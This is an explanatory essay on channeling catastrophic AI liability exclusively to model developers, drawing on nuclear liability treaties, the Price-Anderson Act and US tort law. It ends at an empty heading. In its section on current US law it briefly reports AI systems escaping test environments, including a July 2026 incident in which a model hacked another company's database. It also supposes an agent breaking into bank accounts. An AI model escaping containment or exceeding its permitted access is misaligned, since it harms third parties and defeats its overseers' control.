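# Exclusive channeling of catastrophic AI liability to the model developer

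## What channeling means, and who could be sued after an AI catastrophe

Channeling is a legal rule that places all liability for one kind of accident on a single party, which the legislature chooses in advance. Nuclear power is the best-known example. In *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, Ameye (2010) observes that almost every legal regime makes the operator of a nuclear plant, meaning its license holder, exclusively liable for an accident there, even if suppliers or consultants contributed to it. Some writers on AI propose a similar rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Only the developer, the company that trains the model and controls its release, would be liable for a catastrophe.

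Suppose a software company builds an agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) on top of a frontier model and sells it to electricity utilities to help run their grids. The agent sends a series of switching commands that burn out transformers across several states. Hospitals lose power, people die, refrigerated food spoils, and the losses run to billions of dollars. The victims must decide which of many possible defendants to sue.

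### The parties and what each controls

The upstream suppliers are chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers. Chip makers design and sell the specialized processors on which models train and run. Cloud providers own the data centers, and control who may rent computing power and how well customers' stored data is protected. A few firms dominate both markets. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) names Nvidia, Intel and Google for chips, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle for cloud computing. Data suppliers decide what text, images and worked examples they provide for training.

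The developer chooses the data, the training method, the safety tests and the form of release. A fine-tuner trains a finished model further for a special purpose, which can also remove the developer's safeguards. The deployer puts someone else's model to use in a product, service or workflow and decides which tools and permissions the model gets. In the grid example, the deployer is the software company. The user gives the model its instructions. An outside tester, whom the developer brings in to test the model for dangerous behavior, controls how it runs those tests and what it reports.

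One company can fill several of these roles. Google makes chips, rents out computing power and develops models, so a law that shields "suppliers" and exposes "developers" would have to specify when Google counts as each.

A developer's control over a model after release depends on how it is released. With a closed release, customers can use the model only through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off users. With an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download and alter them. Ramakrishnan stresses that this step is irreversible. The developer then resembles a nuclear operator much less, because it no longer runs the model that causes the accident.

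### The legal terms

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. Its most general rule is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else. The developer in the grid example would be negligent if it skipped a test that any careful company would have run and that would have exposed the fault. Following industry custom is not a complete defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

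Strict liability is liability for causing harm, without proof of fault. Under it, the developer would pay for the transformers even if it had tested the model as well as anyone could. Product liability applies to those who make and sell defective products. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as strict in some respects and close to negligence in others. A firm that sold the utilities a physical grid controller containing a faulty model would be an obvious target for a product liability claim.

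The remaining terms concern how several liable parties divide the cost. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them. If a jury put 80% of the fault on the developer, 15% on the deployer and 5% on the cloud provider, the owner of a cold store could still collect the full amount from the cloud provider. Many US states have limited this rule, so the result would vary by state. Contribution is the cloud provider's claim against the other two for their shares. Indemnity shifts the entire loss to another party, usually by contract, as when a deployer promises to cover any damages that a court orders the developer to pay. Nuclear liability lawyers use a broader term, right of recourse, for the right of the party that paid the victims to recover money from another party that contributed to the accident. A developer with this right could pay the cold-store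 owner and then seek to recover the money from a supplier that had sold it corrupted data.

### What a US court would probably do today

No general US statute exempts software from tort liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that Section 230 protects websites from liability for content that third parties post. So every party in the chain could be sued, though some suits might get further than others.

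The standard introduction to the subject is RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for developers, policymakers and other readers without legal training. When it was published, courts had decided almost nothing about general-purpose models. By mid-2026 Ramakrishnan could list a dozen lawsuits, most of them over suicides and other harm to individuals, and none over a mass accident.

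Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues give three situations in which a negligence claim is plausible. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it breaks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model that the developer released without reasonable safeguards. The escape in the first situation was hypothetical in 2024, but in July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database.

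Victims would find it harder to win if a criminal misused the model. Courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's wrongdoing was unforeseeable, and AI companies have weakened that defense by publicly warning about such misuse. But foreseeability is a flexible standard, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for misuse that anyone could have foreseen. They expect states to differ in the same way over AI.

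Victims would also like to avoid proving fault, but the law is less helpful here. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but Ramakrishnan finds that they have generally refused to extend it to people who merely sell or distribute dangerous things. It is also unclear whether product liability applies, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The nearest thing to an answer came in 2025, when a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the core of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, and let product claims go ahead. In January 2026, the chatbot company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones, which ended the litigation without a trial or a ruling on appeal.

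Scholars disagree about whether a negligence claim would succeed against a developer that had been careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that it would fail if no known precaution could have prevented the model's behavior, since there would be nothing the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a large remaining risk can itself be careless, just as courts have accepted that a drug company may breach its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. His doctrinal argument seems stronger, though no court has yet applied it to a model. A 2025 California statute rules out a related defense, that the AI acted autonomously.

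A victim who proves carelessness must also show that it caused the harm. The cold-store owner, for example, would have to show that the missing test would have stopped the faulty commands. Negligence law also gives little protection against purely financial loss, so a shop across the road that lost only a day's sales probably could not claim, though the owner of the spoiled food could. Judges also sometimes limit liability because its size strikes them as unfair.

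Predictions about the liability of anyone other than the developer rest mostly on analogy. Van der Merwe and colleagues expressly left fine-tuners, cloud providers and chip makers to future work. A chip maker would probably get out of a lawsuit early. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court rejected strict liability and negligence claims against the maker of a sound component that someone else had built into a dangerous product. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue for restraint towards developers, but it applies much better to a processor that computes correctly than to a model.

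The same reasoning would protect a cloud provider that only rents out machines. It would give less protection to a provider that let thieves copy a model's weights from its servers or took part in the decision to release the model. The complaint in *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025 over a killing, alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and cloud provider, approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. The allegation is unproven, but it indicates how plaintiffs would try to hold companies other than the developer liable. A data supplier could in principle be liable if it carelessly sold corrupted data, but the victim would have to prove that the model would have behaved safely without that data. That may be close to impossible with systems whose inner workings nobody can read.

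Fine-tuners and deployers are much easier to hold liable. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed, the university may properly be liable, and he doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. A deployer owes a duty of reasonable care when it gives an agent control over switches in a power grid. A deployer that sells the model inside a physical device is also more likely to face product liability.

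A user who causes the disaster on purpose is clearly liable but almost certainly judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages. The liability of outside testers is the least certain, because their duties run mainly to the client that hired them. A victim would have to argue that the tester had also taken on a duty to protect the public. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law carry great weight with US judges, is working on a project on these questions. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld among the project's reporters, the scholars who draft the text.

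### Legal channeling, economic channeling and their usual companions

A legislature could replace all of this with one of two kinds of channeling, which Abraham distinguishes in *Nuclear Liability*. Under legal channeling, victims can claim only against the chosen party, even if someone else was at fault. Under economic channeling, which the United States adopted for nuclear power in 1957, victims can still hold others liable, but the chosen party's insurance or indemnity pays. If Congress adopted legal channeling for AI, a court would dismiss the cold-store owner's suit against the cloud provider. Under economic channeling, the suit could go ahead, and the developer's insurance or indemnity would pay any judgment.

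Nuclear laws usually combine exclusive liability with strict liability, a liability cap (a legal maximum on what the liable party must pay) and compulsory insurance. These are separate rules, though people often speak of them as one. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, strict liability means victims don't have to prove fault, while exclusive liability determines whom they can claim against.

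A legislature can adopt any of the parts without the others. Austria's nuclear liability act of 1998 imposes strict liability with no cap, but does not make the operator exclusively liable. *Domestic Approaches*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, explains that a victim there may sue a supplier, that the supplier can have the claim dismissed by proving that the operator can pay, and that the court may reopen the case if the operator turns out to be unable to. Conversely, under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, a person injured by a government employee's careless work can generally sue only the government, and must still prove the carelessness. Car insurance is compulsory nearly everywhere in the United States, but it does not stop a crash victim from suing the manufacturer.

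The choice between fault and strict liability can affect how much a developer spends on safety when the damage could exceed everything it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and cut the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Advanced measures cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its expected total cost is $60 million with the basic measures ($10 million plus 1% of $5 billion), $75 million with the advanced ones and $205 million with the comprehensive ones. It therefore chooses the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones would cut the expected harm to the public from $2 billion to $200 million.

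Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to do more, because a careful developer may owe nothing. His numbers only partly support this. If a court would excuse a developer that had taken the advanced measures, the developer would do better to spend $50 million on them than to face an expected cost of $60 million. If the court insisted on the comprehensive measures, as weighing costs against harm would suggest, the developer would still be $140 million better off buying the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Neither rule solves the problem of a defendant that cannot pay. Exclusive liability makes this worse because it puts every other defendant's assets out of the victims' reach, which is largely why legislatures pair it with compulsory insurance.

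Supporters of channeling claim that it simplifies claims and insurance. Victims would know whom to sue, courts would not have to divide fault among eight kinds of party, and one company would buy one large policy, where many companies now have to insure against the same accident. Critics claim that it gives chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers and deployers less reason to take care, because they would not pay for accidents they helped cause. Both claims depend on present law. If courts would dismiss most suits against a chip maker anyway, barring those suits would save victims little trouble and do little to reduce the chip maker's care. But negligence law already reaches deployers and fine-tuners, so exempting them would remove a real threat of liability.

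## The nuclear conventions, where only the operator can be sued

Legal channeling in its strictest form comes from two treaties. Mostly Western European governments signed the Paris Convention on 29 July 1960, and it took effect in 1968. A conference held by the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Vienna Convention, meant for countries worldwide, in May 1963, and it took effect in 1977. The European Commission's *Study on the insurance, private and financial markets* recounts that governments had concluded in the 1950s that a reactor accident could harm people across a border, so the compensation rules had to be international. If the cold store in the earlier example had stood downwind of a damaged reactor in one of the member countries, its owner could have sued only the reactor's operator.

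### Who the operator is, and what it must pay for

The *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, consolidated text, 2022) defines the operator of a nuclear installation as the person whom the competent public authority has designated or recognized as such. The *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1977) uses an almost identical definition. The *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020), the member governments' official commentary, explains that the authority normally names the license holder and that a court must accept its choice. Victims and companies therefore cannot dispute in court who the operator was.

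An operator that ships spent fuel off its site also stays liable until another operator accepts liability in a written contract or, if the contract does not address liability, takes charge of the fuel. The new operator must have a direct economic interest in the fuel. Otherwise companies could save on premiums by assigning the risk to an operator in a country that requires little insurance. If thieves take nuclear material, the operator that last had it remains liable, a rule that could also apply to stolen model weights.

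The original Paris text, reprinted in the UK Treaty Series' *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1968), covered death, injury and property damage. A protocol signed in 2004 and in force only since 2022 added other kinds of loss, including the cost of restoring a damaged environment, the cost of preventive measures and income lost by people who make their living from the environment. National law decides how far each of these extends. A hotel on a contaminated beach could probably claim for lost bookings, a kind of financial loss that US negligence law mostly leaves with the victim. The operator does not owe compensation for the wrecked plant itself, so the compulsory insurance money goes to outsiders.

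Liability is strict, so victims need only prove that the nuclear accident caused their damage. If an explosion and a release of radiation wreck the same building and nobody can reasonably separate the effects, all of the damage counts as nuclear. The operator has few defenses. Both treaties excuse it if war or insurrection directly caused the accident. Both originally did the same for exceptional natural disasters, unless national law provided otherwise, but the 2004 Paris protocol removed that defense.

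The liability limits were low at first. The 1960 Paris text set the operator's maximum liability at 15 million units of account, each then worth one US dollar, and let countries set it as low as 5 million. The Vienna Convention let countries cap liability at any figure from $5 million upwards. The current Paris text instead sets a minimum, requiring each country to make its operators liable for at least €700 million per accident, with lower figures for low-risk installations and for transport.

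### The bar on other claims, and the narrow right of recourse

Article 6 of the Paris Convention channels liability in two short paragraphs. Under paragraph (a), victims can claim compensation only from the operator, or directly from its insurer where national law permits. Under paragraph (b), nobody else is liable for the damage. Article II of the Vienna Convention contains the same bar. The exceptions are marginal. For instance, older transport treaties continue to apply, and a person who deliberately causes damage can be liable when the operator is not, such as in wartime.

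Both treaties also allow the operator recourse only where a contract expressly grants it, or against an individual who intended to cause the damage.

If a contractor's welder sabotages a cooling pipe, the operator compensates the victims and may then sue the welder, who almost certainly could not pay. It may not sue the contractor, because the commentary expressly rules out recovery from the individual's employer. If the contractor instead fakes the test certificates for its welds to save money and a pipe bursts, the operator recovers nothing unless its contract provides for recourse, because nobody meant to cause nuclear damage. Neither treaty makes an exception for a supplier's gross negligence.

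The contract exception is less generous than it looks, because a supplier that accepts such a clause takes back the risk the treaty removed. It would then have to insure against a reactor accident or risk its own assets. A supplier with few competitors can refuse the clause.

### The reasons that governments gave

The commentary gives two main reasons for channeling. First, suppliers would not have to buy their own insurance against a nuclear accident, which they could hardly obtain anyway, so the available insurance could go to the operator. Second, channeling would avoid long lawsuits and countersuits over who was legally liable. Member governments adopted this version of the commentary in November 2016, so it shows how they have come to justify the rule but is only indirect evidence of what the negotiators thought in 1960.

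The litigation argument has some force. Hundreds of companies may contribute to a reactor, and according to the commentary, victims would have great difficulty proving which of them was legally responsible. Under ordinary product liability law, a victim might sue the supplier of a part with a hidden defect, and that supplier might blame the designer or the operator.

But strict liability already solves most of this problem for victims. Even if suppliers could also be sued, the cold-store owner could collect from a strictly liable operator without proving fault. The operator and the pump maker could then argue for ten years about who should bear the cost. Exclusive liability spares the companies that dispute, which matters to victims mainly if it delays their payments.

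Defenders of the rule can answer that operators do run out of money or reach a liability cap, and that without the rule victims would then sue every supplier they could. Those suits would be slow and expensive, but victims the operator had not paid in full would bring them, and exclusive liability leaves those victims with no one else to sue.

### Why stacked policies use up insurance

A severe reactor accident is too big for any single insurer to cover, so the insurers in a country typically form a pool. Each member pledges a fixed sum that it will risk on one reactor, and the pool sells a single policy backed by all the pledges. Pools also reinsure one another, taking on part of each other's risk for part of the premium. The total that all these insurers will risk on one site is called capacity, and it doesn't increase just because more companies ask for policies. *NTPL Insurance Capacity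 Available*, a survey of cover for reactors in the European Union, found that most of the capacity from outside the EU came from foreign pools reinsuring the national ones.

Suppose insurers worldwide will risk at most €1 billion on a particular reactor. If only the operator can be liable, it can buy a policy for the whole €1 billion. Now suppose victims can also sue the reactor maker, the construction company, the pump maker and the maintenance contractor, and each of these four wants its own policy. One accident could trigger all five policies, so the insurers must keep the total within €1 billion. If they divide it equally, each company gets €200 million of cover.

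A pump then fails, and a court holds only the operator and the pump maker liable. Their two policies pay €400 million. The insurers keep the other €600 million because it covered three suppliers that were not liable. The operator's cover would also have fallen short of the current €700 million minimum. If it had bought that much, the four suppliers would have had €75 million each, and victims of an accident for which the operator alone was liable would have received €700 million. With channeling, they would have received the full €1 billion.

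This is a good argument for one policy per reactor, but it doesn't show that suppliers need immunity. The insurers could write a single €1 billion policy that named all five companies and covered whichever one a court held liable. No insurance capacity would go unused, and victims could still sue the pump maker. The economic channeling in the US Price-Anderson Act comes close to this.

The commentary also claims that insuring suppliers separately would bring victims no additional benefit. That is roughly true of insurance, but it overlooks the suppliers' own assets. If an accident does €3 billion of damage and the insurance pays €1 billion, a reactor maker worth €10 billion could cover the rest. Channeling prevents victims from claiming that money, as it did in Japan after Fukushima, where one company paid and the reactor makers were immune.

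### Suppliers, insurers and victims

American reactor manufacturers told Congress in the 1950s that they could not risk their companies on a single accident, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act did not protect them from European victims suing over a reactor in Italy or Belgium, so exporters wanted protection there as well. Accounts of nuclear law usually trace legal channeling to that demand.

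The official documents are consistent with this account. The preamble to the Paris Convention promises victims adequate and equitable compensation, along with measures to ensure that the development of nuclear energy "is not thereby hindered". The Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary is more direct, listing the exemption of builders and suppliers as one of the regime's three primary objectives, alongside compensating victims and making operators fully responsible without burdening them excessively. Supplier immunity is therefore a declared aim of the treaty as well as a means to faster compensation.

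Insurers influenced the rule mainly through their choices about what cover to sell. They excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary household and business policies, which left the pools as almost the only source of cover. Article 7 of the 1960 text let a country raise or lower the cap in view of the insurance its operators could obtain, so the most that victims could receive depended on what insurers were willing to offer. According to the commentary, insurers in different countries could not collaborate without uniform liability rules.

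*TPL-Nuclear Operations*, from the French nuclear insurance pool Assuratome, describes channeling as a benefit to victims because it spares them separate proceedings against the builder, the supplier and the subcontractors. But victims who could sue several companies would not have to sue them all, and they would have little reason to if the operator were solvent and strictly liable.

Victims benefited from the 1960 convention because they no longer had to prove fault and the operator had to carry insurance. In return, they could sue only the operator, whose liability was capped at a low amount, and they generally had ten years to do so, although radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure. This evidence suggests that the industry's interests weighed more heavily than victims' interests in the original bargain, and that channeling was the part that helped them least.

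Governments have since improved the terms for victims. The 2004 protocol gives them thirty years to claim for death or injury, and requires each country to pay valid claims, up to at least €700 million, if the operator's insurance falls short. The 1963 Vienna Convention already contained a similar guarantee, but only up to whatever cap a country had set. The Paris countries also agreed that only one court in a country may rule on compensation for a given accident. They left the suppliers' immunity and the two grounds for recourse essentially unchanged.

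### Germany, Austria and Greece

The Centre for International Law's *1960 Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2019) reproduces the reservation to Article 6 in which Germany, Austria and Greece kept the right to use economic channeling. Under this arrangement, people other than the operator can remain liable, provided that the operator's insurance or public funds cover them in full, including the cost of defending unjustified claims.

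All three thus objected to the complete removal of a supplier's liability, though their reasons are not in the annex to the treaty. Germany's position is the easiest to explain, because the reservation matched its own Atomic Energy Act of 1959, which left suppliers liable but protected them through the operator's cover. Germany replaced this system with legal channeling when it ratified the Convention in 1975, and it is no longer listed under the reservation in the current text. Greece is still listed, but it has never had a nuclear power plant, so the reservation has had no practical effect.

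Austria went much further. It signed the Convention but never ratified it, and in a 1978 referendum its voters rejected the country's only nuclear power plant before it opened. After that, Austria had no operators or reactor makers to protect, and its main concern was accidents at its neighbors' plants. Its 1998 liability act, described earlier, lets a victim sue a supplier, who avoids liability by proving that the operator can pay.

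Under the 1960 reservation, the operator's insurer or the state would have covered any judgment against the supplier. Under the 1998 act, the supplier may have to pay from its own money, but only if the operator's runs out. Victims thus keep a simple first claim and gain a second source of compensation. This answers most of the litigation argument for channeling, since nobody needs to investigate the suppliers while the operator can pay. It doesn't answer the insurance argument, because a cautious supplier would still want cover in case the operator can't pay.

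No accident has tested the act, and its effect outside Austria is doubtful. If a reactor in the Czech Republic, a member of the Vienna Convention, contaminated Austrian farmland, an Austrian court could hear a farmer's claim against a supplier. But Czech courts would have to apply the treaty, under which the supplier owes the farmer nothing. To collect, the farmer would need to find the supplier's assets in Austria or in another country willing to enforce the judgment.

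Austria's refusal to adopt exclusive liability may also disadvantage its own residents. The current Paris Convention covers damage in some non-member countries, including those with no nuclear installation and those whose liability law follows the same principles, such as exclusive operator liability or an equivalent rule. Austria has a small research reactor in Vienna, and its law has no such rule. After an accident in France, a French court might conclude that the Convention did not cover Austrian victims, unless French law gave them broader coverage, as the treaty allows.

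### The conditions that the rule assumed

Neither treaty specifies when exclusive liability is a sensible rule, but their provisions presuppose several conditions, starting with a licensed site. The regime applies to listed kinds of installation, such as reactors, fuel factories, reprocessing plants and waste stores, and a public authority recognizes an operator for each. The commentary limits the regime to exceptional risks and leaves everything else to ordinary law. The regime excludes uranium mining and finished radioisotopes for hospitals and industry, because ordinary insurance can deal with their dangers. It also excludes fusion plants for now. Suppliers and insurers therefore know before any accident whether the rule applies and who will be liable.

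The rule also assumes that one party controls the danger. The commentary justifies the operator's liability on the ground that the operator is best able to ensure safety. A pump can't cause nuclear harm until it is installed, and the operator decides whether to install it, how often to test it and when to shut the reactor down. The operator can also reject work that falls short. The same reasoning applies to transport, where the sender is in principle liable because it packs the fuel.

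Victims depend most on compulsory cover, because they can sue only the operator. Under the current Paris text, the operator must maintain insurance or other financial security for the required amount. An insurer must give the authorities at least two months' notice before it cancels, and it cannot cancel cover for a shipment already under way. Only victims of a nuclear accident can draw on the money.

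Finally, someone other than the victims must check the suppliers' work. A supplier that neither victims nor the operator can sue has lost the usual financial reason to prevent an accident, though it still has a reputation and contracts to protect. Safety regulation is supposed to replace that incentive, and the commentary presents the Convention as a supplement to regulation. The operator audits its suppliers because the regulator holds it responsible for the plant, and in some countries the regulator also inspects the suppliers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, inspects companies that make safety components.

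Such checks can miss a great deal. In 2016 the French manufacturer Areva disclosed irregularities, going back decades, in the production records of its Le Creusot forge, including records of parts already in service in French reactors. If one of those parts had failed and caused an accident, victims could have claimed only against the plant's operator, Électricité de France. The operator could have recovered from Areva only if its contract with Areva expressly said so.

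## The Price-Anderson Act, where suppliers can be sued but the operator's cover pays

The United States adopted a different rule from the treaties, and did so earlier. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurers would together risk no more than $60 million on one reactor. A government study published in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage. Utilities and reactor makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the business unless it limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957, was meant to guarantee money for victims and to stop the threat of liability from deterring companies.

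The fullest official account of the Act is *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sent to Congress in 2021. Contractors prepared it, and the NRC's chairman approved the final draft (Hanson, 2021, *SECY-21-0072*).

### Why Congress left state tort law standing

The 1957 Act required the operator of a large reactor to buy as much private insurance as it could get, then $60 million. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped everyone's combined liability for one accident at the total, $560 million. The Act did not decide who was liable. The congressional committee behind the bill explained that victims' rights came from state law, and that the bill would interfere with those rights only if damages seemed likely to exceed the money available.

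Congress protected suppliers through the operator's insurance instead. Under this "omnibus coverage", the operator's policy and the government's indemnity covered anyone who might be liable for the accident, whatever their connection with the plant. A state jury could find a pump maker negligent, and the operator's insurer would pay the verdict. Congress therefore did not have to rewrite the tort law of 48 states.

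The arrangement also saved suppliers a lot of paperwork. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) says that companies working on the government's own nuclear sites used to negotiate indemnity agreements at each tier of contractors, and that thousands of firms could face the risk. The group is not neutral, since its eleven members include Westinghouse, Bechtel and Fluor, but the point is fair.

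Channeling depends on the liability cap as much as on the insurance. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that insures every US reactor against claims by the public, told the NRC that the cap makes channeling possible without a special law on who is liable. Once victims have received the maximum, a supplier owes them nothing more, so it has little reason to buy a large policy of its own. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the cap as a rational way to encourage private companies to build nuclear plants.

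Some lawyers wanted to go further, to legal channeling, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences traces to a 1959 report by Harvard Law School and an industry body, the Atomic Industrial Forum. The report argued that a supplier loses control of a part once it delivers it, and that plaintiffs would otherwise go after suppliers because they had more money than operators. It answered the worry about shoddy work by predicting that operators would buy only from the suppliers with the best safety records. The argument about rich suppliers has little force in the United States, where the same fund and cap cover every defendant, but it had much more in Europe, where the Act did not apply.

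In 1975 Congress began to phase out the government's $500 million promise by telling the NRC to make the owners of large reactors share the cost of an accident at any one of them, up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, those charges could total $400 million. Together with the $160 million of insurance then available, they replaced the government's money entirely. Since then the liability cap for large reactors has equaled whatever the industry's own insurance and charges can raise. Reactors below 100 megawatts still have terms close to those of 1957, with up to $500 million from the government.

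### One claim, from the courthouse to Congress

Suppose a pump with a hidden defect fails at a reactor in Ohio, radioactive material escapes, and a nearby cold-storage warehouse has to destroy its stock. The warehouse owner sues the operator, the reactor maker and the pump maker in an Ohio court. Under the Paris or Vienna Convention, a court would dismiss the suits against the two suppliers. In Ohio all three suits can go ahead, but the warehouse owner gains little from suing the suppliers because the operator's policy covers all three defendants.

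Any defendant, or the NRC, can then move the case to the federal district court for the place where the accident happened. Ohio law still governs the claim except where it conflicts with the Act. Congress gave the federal courts this role in 1988, after the Three Mile Island accident led to more than 150 cases in various courts.

What the owner must prove depends on whether the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." It can do so if a substantial amount of radiation has left the site and has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage. The defendants then lose most of their usual defenses. They cannot argue that they took reasonable care, that the victim was careless or that a public body is immune from suit. They also cannot invoke a filing deadline if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The owner has to prove only the damage, its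 cost and that the release caused it. This amounts to strict liability for the pump maker as well as the operator.

Without a declaration, the defendants keep their defenses. This matters even though almost all states have adopted strict liability for such accidents. Most federal courts that have decided the question instead require plaintiffs to show that the defendant exposed people to more radiation than federal safety rules allow, which is harder to prove.

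The operator's own policy pays first. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in July 2025, each site carries $500 million of cover at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes this as a single limit for the life of the policy, so each payment leaves less for later claims unless the pool agrees to restore the limit. Legal costs come out of the same $500 million.

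If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners pay an equal share of the excess for each large reactor in the country, up to about $158 million per reactor. The industry calls this a retrospective premium because the owners pay it after the accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these premiums could raise about $15 billion. If that is not enough, the owners owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to a little over $16 billion. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still included the same two-part requirement in August 2026.

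If an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, the site's policy would pay $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion would come to $100 million per reactor. A company that owned ten reactors elsewhere would owe $1 billion for an accident it had nothing to do with. An owner whose only reactor failed would owe $100 million, 1% of the harm. Victims would also have to wait, with the last installment due in the fifth year, because each reactor can owe at most $24.7 million a year (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The federal court would also have to approve a distribution plan before payments passed 15% of the total.

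If damage exceeds the cap, the President must propose a compensation plan to Congress, which has committed itself to providing "full and prompt compensation". The Act names no source for this money, so payment would depend on what Congress decides at the time. According to the NRC's report, unlikely but severe accidents could exceed the cap.

In 2024 Congress nevertheless extended the Act by forty years, to 31 December 2065. The NRC had recommended a ten-year extension instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains. Until 2065, the size of the fund will depend on how many large reactors stay open. Their number fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, and each closure can take up to $158 million out of the fund.

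### Three Mile Island

The system has faced one serious accident at a commercial reactor. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the second unit of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, the insurers already had money available. Their adjusters advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use. Families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

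The lawsuits took much longer. The pools settled a class action over economic losses, but about 2,000 people also claimed that radiation had made them ill, and their cases went on until 2003, 24 years after the accident. According to the NRC, the insurers paid about $71 million in all, with $42 million going to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. Congressional Research Service (2018) gives a total of about $151 million, which it credits to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The NRC's figure seems more reliable because it comes with a breakdown. Even the higher total is within the $160 million of cover that the NRC's 2021 report gives for 1979, though it exceeds the $140 million in the agency's backgrounder. The two documents probably differ because the insurers raised their limit that year.

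The system worked for families evacuated after the Three Mile Island accident, which lawyers often cite as proof of its success. But the rule that spares victims from proving fault did not apply, because the NRC decided in 1980 that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. People who claimed to be ill therefore had to show that their radiation exposure exceeded federal limits and was linked to their illness. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed ten test cases because the plaintiffs lacked adequate evidence of their doses.

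Legal channeling would not have made the Three Mile Island cases much shorter. The parties disputed whether the radiation had harmed anyone, and a single defendant could have contested that for just as long. Channeling saves time only when the dispute is about which company should pay, and the common insurance had already settled that.

### The owner's suit against Babcock & Wilcox

Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid for public claims and litigation. None of the cleanup money came from the Price-Anderson fund, because the Act's definition of public liability excludes damage to on-site property that the licensee uses to run the plant. The Act therefore does not cover suppliers for that damage either.

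The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, used that gap in 1980 to sue Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed and supplied the reactor, for about $4 billion in federal court in New York. It mainly alleged that Babcock & Wilcox had failed to warn it. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling water too soon. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote internal memos urging the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so when the same mistake destroyed the reactor in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox blamed the utility's operators and their training.

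The trial began in late 1982, and the parties settled in January 1983. Babcock & Wilcox agreed to give the utility $37 million in rebates on equipment and services, which was less than 1% of the claim and about 4% of the eventual cleanup bill. But the suit forced the company to answer in open court for what its engineers had known and when, which no claim under the Act's common insurance had required.

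Even when the operator's insurance covers a supplier's liability to the public, the supplier can still be liable to its customer for the customer's own losses. How much the customer can recover depends on the contract. Reactor makers have usually asked buyers to waive such claims or limit them to a fraction of the price. The threat of a suit also disappears if the same company owns both the plant and the supplier.

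After the accident, the NRC required owners to insure against cleanup costs, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. An owner with that policy has less reason to sue its supplier, though its insurer may want to.

### How this differs from legal channeling

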